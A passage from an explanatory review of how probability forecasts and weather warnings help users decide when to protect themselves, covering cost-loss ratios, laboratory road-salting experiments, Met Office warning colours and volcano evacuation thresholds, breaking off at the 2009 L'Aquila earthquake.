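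Relative economic value avoids some of these assumptions, because users can look up the value at their own cost-loss ratio. *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026) uses AI weather models to decide when electricity companies should send repair crews out ahead of a storm. The value peaks at a ratio of 2.2%, close to the base rate of the event, and falls from 38% one day ahead to 30% five days ahead. To work out how much to spend, a company also needs to know what a power cut costs its customers and how much sooner the waiting crews will restore supply. Sending crews early pays if it costs less than $1,546 per county per day under the study's central assumptions, or less than $15,457 under its most favourable ones.

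### Rain forecasts that lean towards rain

Archives can also show whether forecasters have shaded their probabilities. In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) checked 14 months of the channel's rain forecasts for 42 places in the United States. At the time, its cable network reached more than 87 million households.

In forecasts for the next few days, probabilities between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, but those below 30% and above 90% were not. Overall, the channel overstated the chance of rain, most clearly from April to September.

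This is what we would expect if forecasters considered how viewers would react. People tend to blame the forecaster when they get wet after hearing that rain is unlikely, but few complain when expected rain doesn't come. Forecasters who raise low probabilities for this reason build a low cost-loss ratio into the number that every viewer receives.

The archive cannot prove that this was the motive, because summer showers are hard to predict and a poorly tuned computer model could also overstate rain. But in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim attribute the channel's record to its forecasting policies as well as its tools. One policy was to avoid giving a probability of 50%. Nothing about the weather would justify that rule, so the company was adjusting at least some of its probabilities for other reasons.

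Overstating low probabilities is costly because many real users have low cost-loss ratios, and few television viewers have the archive of past forecasts and outcomes they would need to correct the probabilities.

### What the curves leave out

All these curves measure potential value. They are calculated for imaginary users who know their costs and losses, act on every forecast even after repeated false alarms, and prevent the whole loss when they protect themselves, but real users may do none of these things.

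Researchers also differ in how they choose the cut-off probability at which users act. Some pick the best cut-off for each cost-loss ratio after seeing how the weather turned out. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026), for instance, reports maximum potential values calculated this way. A road manager who has to choose a cut-off before winter could do worse. Almeida and colleagues set a harder test, in which users act when the share of runs predicting the event reaches their own ratio, so any miscalibration costs them money. Value curves from different studies are therefore not always comparable.

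Even an ideal user can act only on what the forecaster publishes. Ben Bouallègue studied this limit using the European centre's extreme forecast index, which measures how unusual the coming weather is likely to be for each place. The index runs from −1 to 1, and the published maps show it in a few coloured bands, mostly for values of 0.5 and above. For heavy rain six days ahead, most values were below 0.5, so the maps left out much of the information that a user with a low cost-loss ratio would need. With 500 cut-offs instead of a handful, the index distinguished heavy rain from other weather much better. He proposed another index whose values tend to be high even when a heavy-rain forecast is uncertain. Shown in a similar number of bands, it was as good seven days ahead as the existing maps were at four.

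## Experiments with people given probabilities, warnings or advice

Value curves are calculated on the assumption that users apply the cost-loss rule without mistakes, and researchers still evaluate forecasts this way. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025), for example, extends relative economic value to more complicated decisions but still assumes a perfect decision-maker. Psychologists and economists have tested this assumption by giving people forecasts and paying them according to how well they use the information. Some of these experiments also test an alternative to probability forecasts, in which the forecaster applies the threshold and tells people what to do.

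### The road-salting game

Roulston, Bolton and colleagues (2006), in *A Laboratory Study of the Benefits of Including Uncertainty Information*, asked 51 students to run an imaginary road maintenance company for three 30-day months. The company began each month with 30,000 tokens. Salting the roads cost 1,000 a night. The penalty for leaving them unsalted on a freezing night ranged from 2,000 on Saturdays to 10,000 on Wednesdays, so a student's cost-loss ratio ranged from 50% to 10%. Afterwards, the experimenters paid a dollar for every 1,000 tokens left in one month, picked at random.

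Every student saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature. The first group knew only that the forecasts were wrong by about 2°F on average. The second group also saw the likely error of each night's forecast, and the third saw both that error and the chance of freezing.

| Average per month, in tokens | Temperature only | Plus likely error | Plus chance of freezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected profit | 14,180 | 15,590 | 15,840 |
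| Actual profit | 14,530 | 14,530 | 14,690 |

Expected profit is the better measure of a decision, because it uses the true probabilities, while actual profit also depends on luck. The extra information raised the students' expected profit by 10% to 12% and reduced their exposure to risk. The difference in actual profit disappeared because of the weather that happened to follow. The third group did not do significantly better than the second, so most of the benefit came from knowing how uncertain each night's forecast was.

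### How far people fall short

Two psychologists at the University of Washington, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, used a version of the game with a single cost-loss ratio. They published the main results in 2012, and LeClerc set out the full data in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014). Salt cost $1,000 and the penalty was $6,000, so a student should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was 17% or more. The game lasted 120 nights. The forecasts were fairly accurate on half of the nights, with an average error of 3.3°F, and the error was twice as large on the other half.

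The analysis covered 284 students. Each saw a temperature forecast, either alone or with one addition: a percentage chance of freezing, the same chance as a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this"), or a recommendation on whether to salt. The table shows the results for the 150 students who saw the accurate forecasts first. The last two columns cover accurate-forecast nights close to the 17% threshold.

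| Forecast | Expected expense above the best possible, per night | Trust (1 to 5) | Salted when the chance was 10–16% | Did not salt when it was 17–23% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 2.1 | 30% | 51% |
| With advice | $293 | 2.2 | 22% | 51% |
| With percentage | $223 | 2.6 | 10% | 65% |
| With frequency | $205 | 2.8 | 21% | 54% |

Compared with the temperature alone, the percentage format cut the excess expense by about 33% and the frequency format cut it by 38%, and students trusted both kinds of forecast more. When the forecasts became less accurate, everyone's decisions got worse, but less so among students given percentages or frequencies. Among the 134 students who saw the inaccurate forecasts first, however, the format made no significant difference to decisions or trust. These students also rated their trust in the later, accurate forecasts at 2.4, compared with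 2.9 among students who had started with accurate forecasts.

Seeing a probability did not lead students to the cost-loss rule. When LeClerc asked how they had decided, only 2 of the 155 who saw percentages or frequencies mentioned comparing the cost with the penalty. Those who reported a threshold put it at about 31% on average with percentages and 27 in 100 with frequencies, well above the cost-loss threshold of 17%. These high thresholds explain why the students with percentages, who wasted the least salt, were also the most likely to leave the roads unsalted when the chance was only just high enough to justify salting. Not salting at a 20% chance costs only $200 more on average than salting, compared with $2,000 more at a 50% chance.

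The students made enough of the expensive mistakes that every group would have done better on average by ignoring the forecasts and salting every night. On the accurate-forecast nights, constant salting cost $1,000, while the four groups' average costs ranged from $1,013 to $1,064. On the other nights, salting was always the right choice, and the groups did even worse relative to constant salting.

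The prize may have encouraged gambling. Students earned a real dollar for every $1,000 in their final balance above $24,000, exactly the amount left to someone who salted every night. They therefore earned nothing by always salting, and lost no real money however far below $24,000 they finished. A real road manager would have more reason to be careful.

### When the forecaster applies the threshold

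Hardly anyone works out the right threshold, so a forecaster who knows it could tell them. This is the strongest practical argument for giving advice, and LeClerc's game suited advice well because every student had the same known cost-loss ratio. The recommendation was to salt whenever the chance of freezing reached 17%, so a student who followed it would have made the best decision every night.

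Students followed the advice for an average of three nights before giving up on it, and their expected expense was not significantly lower than with the temperature alone. On the 60 nights with accurate forecasts, the advice was to salt 42 times, and the temperature stayed above freezing on 25 of those 42 nights. A threshold of 17% makes many such false alarms inevitable, but students who saw only "salting is recommended" could not know that.

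LeClerc then tried explaining the advice to another group of students, either by showing the calculation behind the 17% or by saying why following the advice would pay off in the long run. Neither explanation significantly raised trust or lowered expected expense. The advice did have some effect, since students who received it without an explanation chose wrongly on 35% of the nights near the threshold, compared with 41% for those who saw only the temperature.

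In a third experiment, some students saw the advice together with a probability, and others saw only the temperature. The expected expense was $1,034 a night when the probability was given as a percentage, $1,054 when it was given as a frequency, and $1,121 with the temperature alone. Students who saw both the advice and a probability were still reluctant to salt at low probabilities. When the chance was 17% to 23%, those given a percentage and advice did not salt the roads on 60% of nights, compared with 55% for those given the temperature alone. No group saw a probability without advice, so the experiment cannot show how much the advice added.

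In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2018) made that comparison with 240 students and no story about roads. In each of 100 rounds, a student could pay to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens. Protection cost 25 tokens for half the students and 75 for the others. All knew that the loss would occur in half the rounds on average. Some also received the probability for each round, advice based on the correct threshold, or both. The table gives the share of correct choices.

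| | Cost 25, should protect | Cost 25, should not | Cost 75, should protect | Cost 75, should not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 70% | 28% | 22% | 77% |
| Probability | 78% | 94% | 88% | 81% |
| Advice | 87% | 68% | 62% | 86% |
| Both | 83% | 91% | 82% | 83% |

With a base rate of 50%, students should normally buy protection if it is cheap and go without if it is expensive. Advice worked best when it confirmed this normal choice, and probabilities worked best when the forecast called for a different one. When students should have bought expensive protection, they did so 88% of the time if they saw the probability, but only 62% of the time if they saw the advice. Most people who receive a storm warning are in a similar position to the students with expensive protection, because on an ordinary day they do nothing.

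The three formats differed less over the whole game than these figures suggest. The chances of a loss seem to have been spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If so, students chose correctly in 80% to 85% of rounds with each format. But a student who sees only advice cannot tell whether the choice is close or clear, and may reject the advice when a wrong choice matters most. Among students whose protection was expensive, those who saw only advice took the risk at higher chances of loss, on average, than those who saw the probability.

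When students who saw probabilities made mistakes, they mostly protected too little if the correct threshold was 25% and too much if it was 75%. They behaved as if the threshold were closer to 50% than it was, as LeClerc's students did when they reported 31% instead of 17%. Nearly all of the few measured cost-loss ratios are low, so the same habit would leave real users under-protected.

### False alarms

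Bolton and Katok also found that the more often a student had seen the recommended choice turn out badly, the less likely that student was to depart from the normal choice when the next forecast called for it. This happened even when students were given probabilities, but the effect was larger when they received only advice. In a second study with 118 students, explaining how the advice was calculated reduced the effect slightly but did not significantly increase the share of correct choices.

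Roulston and Smith's model of the villagers and the wolf implied that a forecaster could regain compliance by warning less often. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested this in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* with 388 students, using a salting game with a cost-loss ratio of 20%. Some students received advice to salt when the chance of freezing reached 20%, the correct threshold, and others when it reached 10%, 30% or 40%. Half of the students who received advice also saw the chance of freezing.

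| Advice to salt at | Share of warnings that were false | Expected expense if obeyed | Students with advice only | Students with advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | $963 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | $920 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | $963 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | $1,138 | $1,042 | $997 |

Raising the threshold for salting advice from 20% to 30% saved students $16 a night, a difference that was not statistically significant. Keeping the threshold at 20% and also giving students the probability saved $59. Students who were told to salt only above 40% ignored some of the advice and did better than they would have by following it all.

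The evidence for adding a probability is stronger here than the evidence against raising the threshold. The higher threshold cut warnings from 45 to 30, but the share that proved false fell only from 64% to 60%. No forecast in the game gave more than a 51% chance of freezing, so even the strongest warning was about as likely to be wrong as right. Raising the threshold might restore more trust where confident forecasts are common.

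### Small chances of severe events

The case for advice is strongest when an event is rare and dangerous, because a user should then act on a probability that sounds small. LeClerc tested such a case by adding one night of extreme cold to the salting game. Ordinary salt did not work at 0°F or below, and students without special salt paid a $12,000 penalty if the temperature fell that low. Special salt cost $2,000, and LeClerc divided this by $12,000 to get a threshold of 17% for buying it. But the forecast that night was between 2°F and 6°F, so ordinary frost was practically certain and the choice was really between special salt and ordinary salt, which cost $1,000. The extra $1,000 was worth paying if the chance of 0°F or below was greater than about 8%.

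Different students saw different chances of extreme cold, all above 8%. A third format gave the odds compared with a typical winter night, for example "9.5 times greater". The table shows how many students bought special salt.

| Chance of 0°F or below | 10% | 17% | 24% | 31% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | 28% | 38% | 74% | 83% |
| With percentages | 15% | 17% | 18% | 29% |
| With relative odds | 41% | 65% | 91% | 91% |

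At a 24% chance, ordinary salt would have cost $3,880 on average, yet fewer than a fifth of the students who saw the percentage paid $2,000 for the special kind. Nearly three quarters of those who saw only "3°F" paid for it. Seeing the percentage seems to have reassured the first group. Each student faced this night only once and each cell of the table covers about 24 people, but the gap is too large to be chance.

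Relative odds got people to act, but on ordinary nights students who saw them made worse decisions than students who saw percentages. People also can't apply the cost-loss rule to relative odds, because odds 9.5 times greater than usual could mean a 1% or a 50% chance, depending on the base rate. A forecaster who chooses the format because it makes people act has in effect already decided that they should. LeClerc did not test plain advice on the extreme night, so the experiment can't show whether advice would have worked as well.

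### Reviews and professional users

Ripberger, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities*, searched for every quantitative study of how probability information affects protective decisions and found 327. They report that in nearly all the studies comparing probabilities with yes/no or single-value forecasts, people who saw a probability made better decisions, trusted the forecast more or understood it better. The version published in 2022, *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*, concludes that ordinary people can use probabilities and generally decide better with them if forecasters present them well.

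Ripberger and colleagues cite 15 studies, not all 327, for this conclusion. Joslyn is an author of at least eight of the 15, and Roulston or Bolton is an author of three more. The findings are consistent, but many come from a few research groups using similar games. The comparison is also mainly with forecasts that state no uncertainty, such as "the low will be 35°F", which are easier to improve on than good advice.

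The review recommends putting a number beside any verbal expression, as in "possible (20% chance)", because people interpret words such as "possible" very differently. Mylne (2023), in *Communicating Probability Forecasts*, a review for the UK Met Office, supports this and adds that people judge a percentage by the event it describes, expecting most to consider a 10% chance of a shower low and a 10% chance of a hurricane very high. If so, LeClerc's students may have reacted weakly to a 24% chance of extreme cold because they did not know how rare such cold was. Forecasters could state the base rate next to the probability, which would give people the comparison that made relative odds persuasive while still showing them the probability.

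Tornado warnings in the United States mark an area on a map without giving a probability. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* describes two experiments that compared this format with five versions that gave a probability, and people understood the probabilistic versions better. People may still not act on a warning they understand, like the students who understood "24%" and did nothing about it.

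Professional users have more practice, but they do not simply apply the rule either. *Exploratory Examination of Impact of Uncertainty on Forecast Data Preference* (2019) summarises a survey of German firefighters, police officers and civil servants. Respondents appreciated knowing how uncertain a forecast was but named no single probability at which they would act, as the cost-loss model would predict for people who face many different decisions. But they also tended to avoid making decisions based on low probabilities, which is a mistake when precautions cost little compared with the loss they would prevent. Experienced emergency managers also take mental shortcuts, and their choices change with the format of a forecast and with whether it describes outcomes as gains or losses.

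Officials often want forecasters to help them interpret probabilities as well as provide them. In an exercise run with the US National Weather Service's office in Monterey Bay, local emergency managers generally preferred a graphic showing the chance of exceeding various amounts of rain to one summarising the spread of forecasts. No single graphic met everyone's needs, and the managers asked forecasters to add their own interpretation.

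### What the games leave out

Players of these games risked a few dollars. Bolton and Katok's students earned $17 on average, including $5 for turning up, and LeClerc's could expect to earn $5 to $10 with perfect play. Someone deciding whether to leave home before a hurricane has far more at stake, and may think harder or be too frightened to think clearly. Players also saw the outcome after every decision, up to 120 times in an hour or so. Bolton and Katok's students made better choices as the rounds went by, but few people live through enough hurricanes to learn this way.

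The instructions told players their costs and losses. The cost-loss model assumes that users know their own, but these experiments do not test whether a household can estimate what a flood would cost it. The advice was also right for every player because they all had the same costs, whereas no public warning can be right for everyone. On the other hand, the advice came from an anonymous computer, and a mayor or a familiar local forecaster might persuade more people.

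LeClerc's exclusions may also have made students look worse than they were. In the false-alarm experiment he removed those who salted every night, because he presumed they were securing the minimum prize. Their expected expense was $1,000 a night, lower than the average of any group that received only advice.

Luck affects the results of trials with real users, a problem Roulston and colleagues avoided by calculating expected profit. A farmer who insures against a flood that never comes is worse off that year, even if the decision was right. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) proves that a trial comparing the incomes of farmers who do and do not receive forecasts will not, in general, give a valid confidence interval for the forecasts' expected benefit. It proposes counting the farmers who change a decision because of the forecast,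 and shows that under certain assumptions at least that many have benefited. The method works only if people change their decisions in the right direction. On LeClerc's night of extreme cold, it would count the students who decided against buying special salt because of the 24% chance.

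## Weather warnings and evacuations in practice

Outside the laboratory, users don't have a table of their costs and losses, and forecasters know that the public may misread their numbers. Forecasters therefore tend to take on some of the users' decisions, while users make some of their own judgments about the probabilities.

### Forecasters who adjust for the public

In early summer 1972, seven years after the US Weather Bureau made rain probabilities official, Murphy and Winkler (1974, *Probability Forecasts*) surveyed the forecasters who issued them. They sent out 1,015 questionnaires and got 689 back. Among other things, they asked whether forecasters' official probabilities ever differed from their own judgement, and why.

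Their impression of how the public interpreted the numbers influenced about half of the forecasters. Some moved their probabilities towards a yes/no forecast, and others moved them towards the base rate. A forecaster who believes the chance of ice tonight is 20% but leans towards "no" might publish 10%, and the shop with a cost-loss ratio of 12.5% would leave its car park unsalted. If the base rate for ice is 10%, a forecaster who leans towards it might publish 35% on a night with a 45% chance, and the builder would leave the slab uncovered.

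Between the base rate and 50%, both habits lower the published number. At 70%, one lowers it and the other raises it, so a record that pools many forecasters could look better calibrated than the individual forecasters are.

These forecasters may have adjusted the number to be understood, not to suit anyone's costs. A forecaster who thinks the public hears "20%" as "probably" might publish 10%. But a user who takes the number literally, as the cost-loss rule requires, may then make the wrong decision.

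Murphy and Winkler found that the forecasters were confused about probabilities, and recommended training them as well as educating the public. They also wanted forecasters to make more of their forecasts as probabilities first, then convert them to yes/no forecasts if the public needed that. This way, a forecaster at least knows the probability before choosing a cut-off.

### Clearing snow from the New York State Thruway

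The supervisors who keep snow off a motorway are closer to the model's user, since they face the same decision many times each winter. In *Understanding user decision making and value of improved precipitation forecasts*, Stewart, Pielke and Nath (2001) studied the New York State Thruway, a 496-mile road with a snow budget of about $10 million a year. They interviewed supervisors at five of its 23 maintenance depots and watched the Albany crew work through a storm in March 1999.

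The supervisors thought failing to send trucks out when snow came was much worse than sending them out unnecessarily. They would rather risk several wasted trips than miss one storm, which amounts to a low cost-loss ratio. If four wasted trips are as bad as one missed storm, then L − C equals 4C, and the trucks should go out whenever the chance of snow is above 20%. No supervisor worked with a figure like this, though. Stewart and colleagues describe the supervisors' decisions as intuitive, and say they could not always explain exactly what made them act.

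The supervisors also did part of the forecaster's job. Salt works best if it is on the road before the surface freezes, so they needed to know the pavement temperature, which nobody forecast for them. They worked it out from weather forecasts, hourly reports from other depots and their own patrols. Most also thought they could make better local forecasts from a radar display than a private forecasting firm had given them, although they had no training in interpreting radar. A forecaster who left every decision to the supervisors but predicted only air temperature and snowfall would still not have given them the forecast they needed.

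They also faced several decisions rather than a single choice between protecting and not protecting. Extra drivers needed 30 minutes to two hours to arrive, and the depot had to pay them for at least four hours. Loading a truck with salt took 15 minutes, and the crew could change the amount of salt at any time during the storm. Each step has its own cost and so its own action threshold. Calling in a crew can be worthwhile at a probability too low to justify spreading salt.

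Stewart and colleagues hoped to calculate what better forecasts would be worth to the Thruway. Because the supervisors were rarely caught unprepared, the researchers expected most of the gain to come from fewer wasted trips. They spent months matching 4,532 short-range forecasts with notes kept by toll staff, but the notes gave descriptions such as "flurries" rather than amounts. They also could not find out how much clearing snow reduces accidents or how many miles people drive in bad weather, so they gave up on a dollar figure.

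Even a professional road agency could not look up its cost-loss ratio, because the figures needed to calculate L were missing. The cost of protecting was also hard to settle. One cited estimate put the damage from each ton of salt at $113 for corroded vehicles and $615 for bridge repairs. A supervisor who counts only wages, fuel and the price of salt has a lower ratio than one who includes this damage, and a forecaster can't say which ratio is right.

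### One colour for everyone

Households have less time and information than road supervisors, and weather services usually send households warnings. The UK's National Severe Weather Warning Service has based its warnings on expected impacts since 2011. *Met Office Weather Warnings* (Clements, 2025) describes it as a single service for the public and emergency responders, covering eight types of weather up to seven days ahead. A forecaster at the Met Office, the national weather service, judges how bad the effects will be and how likely they are, then uses a grid of these two judgements to decide whether the warning is yellow, amber or red.

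The Met Office's *What are the National Severe Weather Warning Service Impact tables?* says that a moderate impact from rain includes some flooded homes and longer journeys, while an extreme impact includes widespread flooding, danger to life and communities cut off for days. The same rainfall can have different impacts depending on the time of day, how wet the ground is and whether there is a local event. The forecaster therefore has to estimate harm as well as weather, but for a whole area rather than for any one user.

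Impacts also depend on what people do. If a red warning for snow keeps drivers at home, fewer vehicles get stranded, and the warning may look exaggerated afterwards. Impacts are hard to forecast because the forecast itself can prevent them.

Warnings of the same colour can represent different forecasts. According to the Met Office's *Weather warnings guide*, many yellow warnings mean that moderate impacts are very likely, while others mean that much worse impacts are possible but unlikely. The guide therefore advises people to read the warning and check which box the forecaster has ticked on its matrix of likelihood and impact. A delivery company, for example, might ignore a near-certain half-hour delay but take precautions against a small chance of losing a van in a flood.

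In October 2026 the Met Office and the UK's flood agencies adopted a common warning matrix. Netweather's *Warning matrix update ensures UK alerts display accurately on smartphones and apps* reports that the matrix's likelihood labels now include percentages. Phone software had been putting UK warnings in the wrong category because it relies on words such as "moderate" and "extreme" rather than colours. The new labels match the international standard.

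Forecasters have also used a computer tool that suggests a warning colour based on how many ensemble runs predict severe weather. *A decision theoretic approach for issuing natural hazard warnings*, by Economou, Stephenson and colleagues, sets out the rule the tool used at the time.

| Colour | The tool suggests it when |
|---|---|
| Yellow | the chance of at least low-impact weather is above 40%, or there is any chance of medium-impact weather or worse |
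| Amber | the chance of at least medium-impact weather is above 40%, or the chance of high-impact weather is above 20% |
| Red | the chance of high-impact weather is above 60% |

The colours therefore work as three warning thresholds. For high-impact weather, a household that waits for red acts as if its cost-loss ratio were 60%, and one that waits for amber acts as if it were 20%. No colour matches a ratio of 10%, so a household with that ratio should act on some yellow warnings but not others, and it needs information other than the colour to tell which.

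### Whose losses should set the colour

Economou, Stephenson and colleagues (2016), in *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings*, compared the Met Office tool, whose thresholds did not come from stated costs, with a system that starts from such costs. They assigned a loss to every combination of warning and weather, estimated the probability of each kind of weather from past forecasts, and chose the warning with the lowest average loss. This is the cost-loss rule with four actions and four outcomes instead of two of each.

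One table lists losses for a typical member of the public, and another lists losses for the forecaster, which come from embarrassment at false alarms and missed events. Both tables assign a loss of 100 to a day of high-impact rain with no warning. When a red warning is followed by very little rain, the member of the public loses 25 from taking precautions, while the forecaster loses 70.

If the chances of very low, low, medium and high impacts are 55%, 15%, 15% and 15%, the two tables give these average losses.

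| Warning | Member of the public | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Green (no warning) | 38.7 | 27.0 |
| Yellow | 22.6 | 23.0 |
| Amber | 20.6 | 30.5 |
| Red | 25.0 | 47.5 |

An amber warning is best for the member of the public and a yellow one for the forecaster, although both accept the same probabilities. The Met Office tool would also suggest yellow.

Economou and colleagues used one winter of rainfall data from Devon, in south-west England, to derive a warning rule for each table. Their counts from that winter's twice-daily observations show that the two rules would have treated the same forecasts differently.

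| | Rule for the public | Rule for the forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| No warning before high-impact rain | 0 of 17 | 5 of 17 |
| Red warning before high-impact rain | 11 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
| Some warning before very little rain | 75 of 284 | 4 of 284 |

The rules and the counts came from the same winter, so the rules would probably do worse on new data. In the following winter, the Met Office tool's warnings resembled those of the forecaster's rule, and the tool suggested red only once. This doesn't prove that the Met Office was protecting its reputation, because Economou and colleagues invented both sets of losses, and human forecasters made the final decision on real warnings. But if an agency hasn't said whose losses its thresholds reflect, nobody can rule out that they partly reflect its own.

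They also found that the raw ensemble overestimated the probability of high-impact rain. A better-calibrated estimate, based on the previous winter's forecasts and outcomes, reduced total losses for both the public and the forecaster. Improving the probability and choosing the threshold are separate tasks, and a service can get either wrong.

Vague impact categories make it harder to check either task. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, point out that two forecasters who agree on the probabilities may issue different warnings if nobody has defined the impacts precisely. They also show that a risk matrix can give perverse results. If a service warns when the chance of any category of weather reaches 10%, a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme weather produces no warning, while an 11% chance of moderate weather alone produces a yellow one. The first forecast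 is more alarming, since it gives a 27% chance of weather that is at least moderate.

Taggart and Wilke propose asking forecasters for the chance of weather that is at least moderate, at least severe, and extreme. The service sets the colour for each combination of severity and probability in advance, after consulting the people who use its warnings, and issues the highest colour that applies. Taggart and Wilke also provide scoring rules that give forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability category they believe is correct. This separates estimating probabilities from deciding when to warn, even within one agency, because forecasters who exaggerate to make a warning more likely can expect a worse score. Taggart and Wilke acknowledge that the Met Office's practice may be closer to their scheme than its published grid suggests, and the tool's rule does use chances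 of "at least" a given impact.

### How often to warn about rare events

Someone still has to choose the threshold. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, analyses what happens as events become rarer. Suppose users act on every warning, at a cost of C, and avoid a loss of L each time the warning is right. If the service catches a share H of all events, following its warnings is cheaper than never acting only when

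warnings issued per event < H / (C/L).

If users have a cost-loss ratio of 10%, a service that correctly warns of half of all events can issue up to five warnings per event. But the most extreme events are usually the hardest to forecast. If the service correctly warns of only 5% of them, it must issue fewer than one warning for every two events. Stephenson concludes that a service trying to minimize its users' average expense should warn of vanishingly rare events much less often than they occur.

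The best number of warnings changes if users mainly want to avoid very bad months. Stephenson's example is an event that happens on one day in 30, with a cost-loss ratio of 10% and a moderately skilful forecaster. Issuing about three warnings a month gives the lowest average expense, 19% below that of never acting. Issuing about seven minimises the monthly total that is exceeded only one month in a hundred. The extra warnings work like insurance, and they raise average expense to almost the same level as with no warnings at all. The example treats days as independent, but in a heatwave or a stormy spell one bad day makes another more likely, and Stephenson expects this to make the bad months worse.

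A forecaster can calculate the effects of both policies, but the choice depends on how much users will pay to avoid the worst months.

### The case for a common signal

Warning services have good reasons not to publish only probabilities. Many people cannot work out a cost-loss ratio, and the Thruway study suggests that some professionals cannot either. A family that has never been flooded has little idea what a flood would cost, and may have an hour to decide.

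A service that sets the warning threshold for users can also consider harm to others. A driver stuck in a snowdrift may block the ploughs and put rescuers at risk, but may consider only the value of the journey when deciding whether to travel. If each driver applies the cost-loss rule to private costs alone, too many will set out. A common warning can then lead to a lower average expense across all users than a probability forecast that everyone understands perfectly.

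Some protection also works only if people act together. A council either closes a road or leaves it open, and emergency services, schools and train companies need to prepare for the same situation. In *Common Warnings Framework for flood risk in England and Wales*, Lattimore, Millard and colleagues (2026) link the recent British changes to this need for coordination. They say events such as Storm Bert, which caused flooding in November 2024, showed the importance of clear and consistent messages across organisations. Messages could be inconsistent because "medium" described a likelihood or an overall level of risk in the *Flood Guidance Statement*, the daily flood forecast for emergency planners in England and Wales, but an impact in Met Office warnings.

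These arguments are strongest for decisions that one body makes for many people. A body that closes a road is itself a user, with a cost and a loss that cover everyone affected, and it can set its own threshold and explain it. The arguments are weaker for decisions that people can make individually, such as moving a car off low ground. For those, a shared warning colour helps people who don't know their own threshold but misleads people who know theirs.

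A service can give both advice and probabilities. The percentages in the new British grid are a step towards this, and laboratory players made better decisions when the advice came with a probability. Economou and colleagues suggest going further, with a website where users enter their losses once and then receive warnings tailored to them by text message. The user would set the threshold, the forecaster would supply the probability, and a computer would compare the two. But users would still have to know their losses, and authorities would still have to make shared decisions, such as whether to close a road.

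### When to evacuate a volcano

One body decides whether to evacuate a city, and both the cost and the potential loss are very large. Marzocchi and Woo (2007) observed in *Probabilistic eruption forecasting and the call for an evacuation* that a few individuals usually make this decision subjectively, with little quantitative help. In *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*, Marzocchi and Woo (2009) worked out an evacuation threshold for Vesuvius, the volcano beside Naples.

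They needed four quantities:

- N, the number of people in the area;
- R, the economic cost of keeping one person away from home;
- V, the amount that the authorities are willing to pay to save a life;
- E, the share of residents who would owe their lives to the evacuation if the volcano erupted.

The cost of evacuating is N × R, and the loss it would prevent is N × E × V. The number of people cancels, so the threshold is

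C/L = (R/V) / E.

For R they took three months of Italian economic output per person, about €8,000. They inferred V from a scheme that offered families €30,000 to move away from the volcano permanently, or about €8,600 a person for a family of three or four. Explosive eruptions large enough to threaten the surrounding towns had occurred about 1.5 times per thousand years, and each would sweep about 15% of the area with pyroclastic flows, fast currents of hot gas and ash. A resident's chance of dying this way over 40 years was therefore about 1%. Paying €8,600 to remove a 1% chance of death implies a value of about €860,000 per life, which they rounded down to a minimum of €800,000.

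E is estimated at 10%, because the flows would miss most of the area and some residents would not leave in time. R/V is 1%, so the threshold is 1% divided by 10%, which is 10%. Nine out of ten evacuations called at that probability would be false alarms.

The threshold is only as reliable as these inputs. If the authorities valued a life at €4 million, the threshold would fall to 2%. If the evacuation would save the lives of only 5% of residents, it would rise to 20%. Marzocchi and Woo stress that the figures are illustrative and that the civil protection authorities might need to revise many of them. They also leave out the damage that a false alarm does to trust in later warnings, which they hope public education can limit.

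The same formula gives different thresholds for different places and people. At Campi Flegrei, a wide volcanic area west of Naples, nobody knows where the next eruption will break out. Marzocchi and Woo divide the area into squares a kilometre across and estimate the chance that a flow will reach each one. Without an evacuation, a flow would kill nearly everyone in a square it hit, so E is close to 1 and the threshold is about 1%. They compare this threshold with monthly probabilities, although the cost covers three months away from home. A square with a steady chance of 0.5% a month would reach 1.5% over three months, so the map probably includes too few squares. Frail people are more likely to die from ash and heat, so their threshold is lower and they should leave first.

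The formula can also be used to decide how large an area the emergency plan for Vesuvius should cover, which is disputed. About one in ten dangerous eruptions would be big enough to threaten an outer zone beyond the present evacuation area, so even if officials were certain that a dangerous eruption was coming, the chance of one that large would be only about 10%. Evacuating the outer zone would be worthwhile only if more than 10% of its residents would owe their lives to the decision, which Marzocchi and Woo think unlikely.

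Once the probability is above the threshold, officials may still want to wait for the next scientific bulletin. By Marzocchi and Woo's reasoning, if the danger is as likely to rise as to fall, officials should evacuate at once whenever waiting would leave more than an extra 10% of residents behind when the volcano erupts. Around Naples, where blocked roads could slow an evacuation, a delay of a day or two might leave that many behind.

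Scientists who must decide themselves tend to wait too long. In exercises that simulated eruptions near Naples and Auckland, some volcanologists wanted to call an evacuation only when an eruption was fairly probable. Marzocchi and Woo think waiting is understandable, because scientists risk blame for false alarms, but a poor policy for the people in danger. A 5% chance of a deadly flow seems intolerable to someone living in its path, even if a researcher considers it weak evidence. They recommend that scientists estimate the probability and that officials, well before a crisis, choose the rules for weighing costs and lives. An inquiry into a false alarm could then check whether each group did its job.

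### The L'Aquila earthquake

In early 2009, a long series of small earthquakes shook L'Aquila, a city of about 70,000 people in central Italy. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, alarmed residents by predicting a larger one from measurements of radon gas. On 31 March, Italy's Civil Protection Department convened its scientific advisers, the Major Risks Commission, in the city. The experts said a large earthquake was unlikely in the short term but they could not rule it out.

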